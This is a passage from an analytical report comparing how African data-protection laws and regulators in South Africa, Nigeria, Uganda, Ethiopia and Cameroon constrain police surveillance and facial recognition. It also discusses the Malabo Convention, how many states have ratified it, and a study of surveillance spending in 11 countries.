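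South Africa's Information Regulator describes itself as subject only to the law and the constitution, and accountable to the National Assembly. The Assembly recommends the regulator's members, the president appoints them, and Parliament funds the regulator. On paper, this makes it more independent of ministers than the Nigerian Commission. The regulator can issue an enforcement notice telling an organisation what to fix or stop. Ignoring the notice is an offence, and the regulator can fine the organisation up to 10 million rand. The Act, as published by ICT Policy Africa, also lets people sue for interference with their personal information.

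In July 2023 the regulator used these powers against the Department of Justice, fining it 5 million rand. Ransomware had disabled the department's systems in 2021, and the regulator found that the department had let its security software licences lapse. The department then failed to comply with an enforcement notice. In December 2024 the regulator fined the Department of Basic Education the same amount over the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers. That department contested the order in court.

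South Africa's regulator has also issued an enforcement notice to the police, ordering them to apologise publicly after officers circulated the personal details of women raped near Krugersdorp in 2022. This is the most direct evidence from either country that a data-protection regulator can give orders to the police. But the police had no reason to defend the leak, and a surveillance programme that senior officers wanted to keep would be a harder case.

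### The amaBhungane judgment

The stronger South African precedent on surveillance came from the Constitutional Court. Sam Sole, a journalist at the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism, learned that the state had recorded his phone calls. He and the centre challenged the country's interception law, which lets a designated judge authorise such recordings in secret.

In February 2021 the court found several faults in that law. It did not ensure that the designated judge was sufficiently independent, and it never required the state to tell people afterwards that it had listened to them. Only the state appeared before the judge, so nobody argued the target's side. The law also gave too little protection to lawyers and journalists, and its rules for storing and destroying intercepted material were inadequate. The court gave Parliament three years to correct these faults. In the meantime,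 officials had to notify targets within 90 days of an interception order's expiry, unless a judge allowed a delay. They also had to tell the judge if a target was a lawyer or journalist.

The court also considered bulk interception, in which the state collects large volumes of communications without choosing individual targets. The government relied on a statute that set out the general functions of intelligence agencies, but the court held that this did not authorise such an intrusive practice. The judgment did not cover street cameras, but someone challenging them could argue by the same reasoning that the police's general duty to prevent crime does not authorise the mass scanning of faces. A court might reject that argument because people expect less privacy on a public street than on the telephone.

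The government did not introduce a bill to amend the interception law until August 2023, less than six months before the court's deadline. A separate intelligence law, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in March 2025, gave bulk interception a statutory basis. The court had ruled that bulk interception needs a statute, and a government can meet that requirement with one that permits the practice.

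### Crime and private cameras

Jili attributes South African demand for surveillance to high crime rates, and some of that demand comes from private customers. Vumacam, for example, supplies security companies with footage from thousands of street cameras in and around Johannesburg. In Nairobi, by contrast, the police operate the control centre.

The South African Act covers private bodies as well as public ones, so a camera company needs a lawful reason to collect footage and must keep it secure. The Act's security exemption covers processing "by or on behalf of a public body". A private network that watches a street for residents is outside the exemption, even if its footage is useful against crime. If the police ask the same company to follow a suspect, it could argue that it is acting on their behalf. It could then claim the exemption for searching footage that it had legal duties over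 when it collected it.

### The two security exemptions

Nigeria's exemption frees public authorities from most of the duties in Part V of the Act when they process data for criminal investigations or national security. They do not have to tell people about the processing, carry out an impact assessment or follow the extra restrictions on biometric data. Four sections still apply, requiring fair and limited use of data, a lawful basis, a data-protection officer in large organisations and notice of security breaches.

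The exemption is also subject to "the rights and freedoms under the Constitution", and authorities using it to fight crime must act under a law passed by the National Assembly or a state assembly. Processing for national security must be necessary. The exemption does not mention Part VI, which gives people the rights to see and correct their data and to object to its use, so on a plain reading those rights still apply. But the Act defines the authorities that may claim the exemption so broadly that they include foreign governments. In 2024, Aaron Olaniyi Salau called for rigorous enforcement and for the national security exemptions to be spelt out.

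The South African clause, reproduced in Acts Online's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), begins, "This Act does not apply to the processing of personal information". Its first security exemption covers work by public bodies that "involves national security", including defence and public safety, so the regulator has no power under the Act over that processing. A second exemption covers the detection and investigation of crime, but only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards for the data.

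The first part, on national security, is dangerously open-ended. LawLibrary's *Guidance note on exemptions from the conditions for lawful processing* (2021), which reproduces the regulator's guidance, states that no South African law specifically defined national security at the time. It also explains that an organisation still covered by the Act can be excused from a particular duty, but this at least requires an application to the regulator.

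### A protest under both laws

Suppose the police film a protest, use facial recognition to compare everyone in the crowd with the photographs in the national identity database, and keep the resulting list of names.

In Nigeria the police could use the exemption for criminal investigations to skip the impact assessment, but they would still need a lawful basis and a specific purpose. People gave their photographs to prove who they were, so the police would have to show that identifying demonstrators was compatible with that purpose. The Act's test for compatibility includes the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. Searching every face to find one person suspected of violence would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that an organisation may use only the data it needs.

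A protester could ask the police whether they held data about her and then complain to the Commission. If she never learned about the search, the Commission could still investigate on its own initiative. It could order the police to stop the matching and pay her compensation. Because a police force has no sales, the maximum penalty would be only 10 million naira, about US$7,000 at late-2025 exchange rates, unless a court counted its budget as revenue.

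The police could reply that the search was necessary for national security. They could also argue that the Commission can only issue guidance on exempt work, citing a clause that lets it issue a guidance notice about exempt processing that breaks the basic principles. The better reading is that the notice is an additional tool, since the Act expressly keeps those principles in force and lets the Commission order compliance with any of the Act's requirements. Enforcing the order could still be awkward, because if the Commission obtained a warrant to search police premises, a law enforcement officer would have to accompany its staff.

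In South Africa, the police would first argue that the protest involved public safety. If a court agreed, the regulator could not consider a complaint about the search, and a protester would have to rely on the constitution. If the police instead claimed to be investigating offences, they would have to identify legislation with adequate safeguards. They could cite the criminal procedure rules on fingerprints and photographs, but Parliament wrote those mainly for suspects, and most people at a lawful protest are not suspects.

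If neither limb applied, the Act would still let police process biometric data when enforcing criminal law, but they would have to respect the purpose for which the state collected it. They might also need the regulator's prior approval, which the Act requires when an organisation links records held by different bodies by using identifiers, such as identity numbers, for a new purpose. Anyone could complain, including a campaign group. The regulator could order the police to stop, and fine them up to 10 million rand if they refused.

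In this example, a protester starts from a better position under the Nigerian statute, because a complaint is likely to get past the exemption. South Africa has the more independent regulator, while the Nigerian official deciding the complaint may need the minister's support to be reappointed.

### Companies and the state

A sceptic could object that fining Meta or a television company shows little about restraining the state, and Nigeria offers good evidence for this. The Commission can keep the fines it collects from companies, has a law enforcement official on its council, and has no prominent case about the country's most expensive surveillance system. Its authority over companies is also limited. In October 2026 its head said that the year's audit filings and registrations were below 5 per cent of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below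 5% of Expected Level*.

South Africa provides the best evidence that a data-protection regulator can act against the state as well as companies. Its regulator has fined two government departments and given an order to the police. But these cases concerned poor security, published examination results and leaked personal details. None required the state to give up a means of surveillance, unlike the Kenyan High Court ruling that halted a national identity scheme. A fine is also a weaker threat to a government department than to a company, because taxpayers bear the loss instead of shareholders.

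In a circular dated 27 July 2026, Nigeria's government told all federal ministries, departments and agencies to comply with the Act, budget for data protection and register qualified data-protection officers with the Commission (Nnamani, 2026, *FG steps up data privacy enforcement in MDAs*). The circular makes the heads of these bodies personally responsible, which may concern them more than a fine on their budget. The government can withdraw the circular, but the duty to appoint an officer is also in the Act and is one of the four duties that still apply under the security exemption. If the police have no such officer, the Commission could order them to appoint one without first settling whether their cameras are lawful.

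## Uganda, Ethiopia, Cameroon and the African Union treaty

Uganda passed a data-protection law in 2019, while Ethiopia and Cameroon had none until 2024. According to Biometric Update, Jili's *Nature* comment focused on Ethiopia and one other country. The outlet's reporter appears to have added Uganda and Cameroon. The three countries' experience gives a rough test of whether passing a law changes how a state uses surveillance.

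### Uganda: cameras under a 2019 law

In December 2020 Jili wrote for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US Defense Department institute, that Kampala's police had bought US$126 million of Huawei cameras in 2019 to control crime. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, dates the contract to 2018 and says it covered all major cities and highways. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* reported that the police had confirmed that the contract was countrywide and that the cameras used facial recognition. Kampala was the first of three phases, according to *Surveillance State*, a report by the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness. If CHRGJ's date is right, the government agreed to the purchase before it had a data-protection law.

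The best-documented abuse involved hacked messages rather than the cameras. Jili cited an independent investigation which found that intelligence officials had used Huawei technology to break into the encrypted messages of the singer and opposition leader Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi). The journalist Frank Kisakye, describing a later report by Unwanted Witness, dates the hacking to 2018. According to that report, Huawei helped the state get into Kyagulanyi's WhatsApp and Skype accounts, and mass arrests followed before and after the 2021 election. Jili treated the episode as support for fears about the cameras. It is good evidence of what the security services wanted to know, but the hacking did not require cameras, and Uganda had no data-protection law in 2018.

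The evidence about the cameras themselves is more recent and less detailed. In April 2026, Wairagala Wakabi, director of the Kampala-based organisation CIPESA, told the international civil society alliance CIVICUS that Uganda uses facial recognition to identify and follow activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. His organisation is well placed to know, but he gives no names or dates in the interview. If he is right, the 2019 law did not prevent this surveillance.

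That law has some effect. Ugandan courts have sentenced executives for data-protection violations, according to the news site AlgeriaTech (2026). But these convictions do not settle which faces the police may search for, or whether the country's data-protection office could inspect a police control room.

In *Parliament's failure to regulate surveillance threatens human rights in Uganda*, Unwanted Witness puts much of the blame on Parliament, saying that members debated and approved money for the cameras in a "legal vacuum". The group calls for a moratorium. Uganda has a data-protection law, so "legal vacuum" may refer to the lack of a law on surveillance itself.

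### Ethiopia and Cameroon: laws before regulators

In his 2020 article, Jili described how Ethiopia had built Woredanet, a network connecting ministers in Addis Ababa with 950 district administrations, without a comprehensive privacy law. The government also regularly shut down the internet for political reasons, which he took as a sign that it might abuse surveillance tools too. Ethiopia's parliament adopted a Personal Data Protection Proclamation on 4 April 2024, and it took effect that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority governance in Personal Data Protection Proclamation*. The law makes the Ethiopian Communications Authority, which also regulates telecoms, responsible for enforcing it.

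The Authority was still preparing for that job almost 16 months later. In November 2025 it held a workshop to present an online portal where organisations must register. Addis Fortune's *ECA Launches Digital Portal to Enforce Data Protection* (2025) called the portal the first practical step toward enforcement. Four supporting directives were awaiting approval, and the Authority was still hiring staff. Jili had recommended that governments and companies cooperate, and the Authority held the workshop jointly with Huawei, a leading seller of surveillance systems.

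The proclamation covers government bodies, but according to the Ethiopian law firm Mehrteab Leul, it does not apply when government agencies exchange information on a need-to-know basis. Facial recognition often relies on such exchanges. Unless a court read "need to know" strictly, the police could obtain every identity photograph in the country without the law applying to the transfer.

In 2022, Cameroon had surveillance cameras in several cities but no general data-protection law. Data Protection Africa lists the scattered rules it did have, including a cybersecurity law, banking secrecy, and a right for telecoms customers to know what providers do with their information. These rules protected telecoms customers more than people filmed by police cameras.

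Cameroon's law, enacted on 23 December 2024, is much broader. It covers biometric data, photographs and video, and forbids processing based on political opinion or ethnic origin, according to Cameroon Tribune's *2024 Data Privacy Law* (2026). Penalties include bans on an organisation's activities, prison terms, and fines of up to 100 million CFA francs. The police would struggle to defend a list of opposition supporters compiled from street footage, unless they can claim an exemption.

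Organisations had until 23 June 2026 to comply. Three weeks after that deadline, the Cameroonian law firm Amadagana & Partners wrote in Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) that the government was still expected to create the regulator by decree. Courts can act in the meantime, as Kenya's did against the country's identity scheme. But the quick court procedure that Cameroon Tribune describes is for stopping the unauthorised release of personal data, so a person who objects to the filming itself would need another legal route.

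### What the Malabo Convention requires

Jili took the slow ratification of the Malabo Convention as a sign that governments did not want to be bound by it. The inference is natural, since a state that ratifies must pass a data-protection law and fund an office that can rule against the government.

The chapter on personal data in the African Union (2014) treaty requires each party to protect privacy in law, punish violations and establish an independent regulator. Members of the government may not sit on the regulator, and its members may not take instructions from any other authority. The state must give it the staff, equipment and money it needs, and the power to audit and fine organisations and, in an emergency, to stop them processing data. Nigeria's Commission would have difficulty meeting the requirement of independence because it must follow a minister's policy directives.

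The treaty is weaker on state security. Article 9 applies the treaty to defence, public security and criminal prosecution, but allows exceptions in other laws, so a state party can exempt its police by ordinary statute. Article 10 requires anyone processing biometric data to get the regulator's authorisation. For government work on security or crime, it appears to require instead a law or regulation made after the regulator has given advice. A minister could therefore approve facial recognition by regulation against the regulator's advice. That regulation would still put the rules in writing, which Kenya has not done for its street cameras.

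In October 2025, Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged states to ratify the convention, saying it provides a framework to curb unchecked digital surveillance, allAfrica reported. Given the exceptions, it would curb such surveillance only where a government chose not to use them. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026) reports a further criticism that the treaty has no mechanism for monitoring whether states comply.

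### Who has ratified it

The treaty needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Jili counted five in 2020, but according to the African Union's (2024) official list, nine states had deposited theirs by then. Thirteen had done so when the *Nature* comment appeared. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, and the treaty took effect 30 days later, on 8 June, almost nine years after its adoption.

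By July 2024 the treaty had 16 parties: Angola, Cape Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it. Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda had not signed. The total was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Youth Democracy Cohort gives a total of 20 for 2026 but does not name the parties. A few states may have joined since, but 16 is the latest figure supported by a list of names.

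Patricia Boshe gives Jili's reading some support in her introduction to *African Data Protection Laws* (2024), a collection edited by Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues. She explains that the African Union cannot compel members to ratify the treaty, so ratification depends on their political will. Chatham House partly blames the treaty's design, which combines electronic transactions, data protection and cyber security. African countries have generally handled these in separate laws with differing definitions. A government might accept the privacy chapter but object to the one on cybercrime.

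Ratification has also been a poor guide to whether a country passes a data-protection law. Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa all passed one without ratifying the treaty. Mozambique and Namibia ratified by 2020 but still had no adequate law in January 2026, according to the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative. The treaty gives the African Union no power to penalise them.

### How many countries have a law

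CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) counts 44 African countries with data-protection laws and 37 with working regulators in April 2026. A report the same month by the payments company Yellow Card gave figures of 45 and 39, according to TechTrendsKE's *45 African Countries Have Enacted Data Protection Legislation, Yellow Card Report* (2026). Raji (2026), in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, counts about 44 of the African Union's 55 members as having laws in December 2025. CIPIT also states that seven countries have no law, but 44 laws among the 54 states it maps would leave ten without one. Seven may instead be the number of countries with a law but no working regulator, which is the difference between CIPIT's two totals.

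TechEconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* (2026) reports Paradigm Initiative's list of 11 places without an adequate data protection law: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Sudan, Sudan and Western Sahara. The list supports a total of about 44 African countries with such a law. Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi had all passed laws since June 2025.

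In his 2022 essays for EPIC, Jili wrote that only half of African countries had data protection laws. That was about right, as Open Government Partnership's *Data Protection in Africa* (2021) had found them in force in 52 per cent of countries in August 2021. But he was wrong to say in a November 2025 interview that almost half lacked legislation. The true share was about a fifth, or about a third if countries whose law has no working regulator are included. He had been using the same fraction since 2020, although roughly a quarter of the continent's countries had passed laws in that time. The shortage of enforcement staff, which he described in the same interview, is now a more common problem than the lack of a law.

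### The study of 11 countries

Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited the March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics. The study covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but not Ethiopia or Cameroon.

The researchers' minimum of US$2 billion covers only known spending on facial recognition and vehicle tracking. According to Inter Press Service, the real total must be higher because of official secrecy and because the team had no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya account for more than half of the known spending. Mauritius spent US$456 million, about US$360 per inhabitant, compared with about US$4 in Kenya. Some of that difference may reflect how much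 each government publishes.

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. They also found large systems in Senegal and Zambia, which in their view face no terrorist threat or serious crime problem.

Almost none of the 11 countries has a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Wakabi told CIVICUS that no country in the study has a legal framework that can balance security with rights. Yet of the 11, only Mozambique is on Paradigm Initiative's list of places without an adequate data-protection law, and five had ratified the Malabo Convention. Complaints that the state aims its cameras at opponents come from Mozambique, where officials reportedly put cameras in opposition areas, but also from Uganda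 and Zimbabwe, which have data-protection laws.

This is the strongest evidence that a general data-protection law does not by itself control surveillance. But the editors campaign on digital rights, and "adequate" is their own judgement. The study also did not compare these countries with similar ones that had no such law, so abuse might have been worse without one.

### Rules for surveillance itself

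The study's main recommendation is a law specifically on surveillance of public spaces, which would define permitted uses and limit how long technology suppliers may keep data. Jili's call to legislate could include such a law, and his final recommendation in Biometric Update's 2022 summary mentions legislation on surveillance technology. Most of his detailed proposals, however, would strengthen data protection. Under a data-protection law, a regulator asks whether the police had a proper reason to use someone's photograph, whereas a surveillance law could forbid the police to scan a demonstration at all.

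The study would also require a judge's permission for some kinds of monitoring, a safeguard that Jili's lists do not mention. Street cameras film everybody, so a warrant would have to control how the police use the footage. This would work well for finding a named suspect in existing recordings, but poorly for live scanning, because the software has to check every passer-by to find that person. The judge would also need to hear someone argue against the police, a protection that South Africa's Constitutional Court found missing from the country's phone-tapping law.

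Jili complained about secrecy but did not recommend publishing contracts, so open procurement is another addition to his proposals. Publishing contracts would help early, while members of parliament can still refuse the money, and in Uganda it would have given them terms to question. It would achieve less in a parliament whose majority wants the cameras.

Both Jili and the study's editors want impact assessments before a system goes into use. Wakabi adds that the assessments should be independent and that governments should publish the results, two points Jili did not specify. The study's recommendations also include ways to compensate or otherwise help people harmed by errors and abuse. ADF Magazine reports that none of the 11 countries currently provides these adequately.

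In *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa*, a brief for the Cape Town institute Research ICT Africa, Dube (2026) explains that courts need help with this work because a judge considering surveillance now has to assess the accuracy and bias of software as well as the grounds for suspecting someone. Dube therefore includes independent technical auditing among seven areas where oversight needs reform, along with courts, parliaments, data-protection regulators, redress, civil society and regional bodies.

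With so many overseers, each could leave a difficult case to another. Dube's most useful point is that people have no independent body with clear jurisdiction over complaints about surveillance. Naming one would be a modest reform, and a protester in Kampala would at least know where to complain.

### Laws copied from Europe

Cameroon modelled its law on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, so the complaint experts made to Nation.Africa about imported laws could also apply to Cameroon's. Boshe also describes earlier national reforms as transplants of foreign frameworks.

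The European regulation is a bad fit for police surveillance, for example, because it does not cover police work against crime, which the EU regulates through a separate directive. A country that copies only the regulation gets detailed rules for banks and websites but none written for the police. The European model also relies on a well-staffed regulator, which Cameroon did not have when its law became fully binding.

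However, a law closer to local political priorities could protect people less. Boshe argues that the African Union has a distinct approach, and points to Article 8 of the Malabo Convention, which recognises the prerogatives of the state alongside the rights of local communities and the purposes of businesses. A police force could cite the state's prerogatives to defend its cameras.

Shared standards are still useful because they give countries tools and guidelines they can use quickly, as Jili pointed out in 2020. Regulators have started to work together. In February 2026, Southern African states discussed forming a bloc of data-protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026). In April, they consulted on a strategy to align their rules, Tech Hive Advisory reported. Morocco's regulator, CNDP (2026), signed a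 memorandum of understanding with Nigeria's in May.

Progress may be slow, because regional blocs have historically had little influence on national laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Cooperation is also more useful against companies than against governments. Morocco's regulator can help Nigeria's investigate a firm that operates in both countries, but it cannot order the Nigerian police to stop a search. It could still share a technical audit. If one regulator found that a widely sold facial recognition system often misidentified people, others could use the result without repeating the test.
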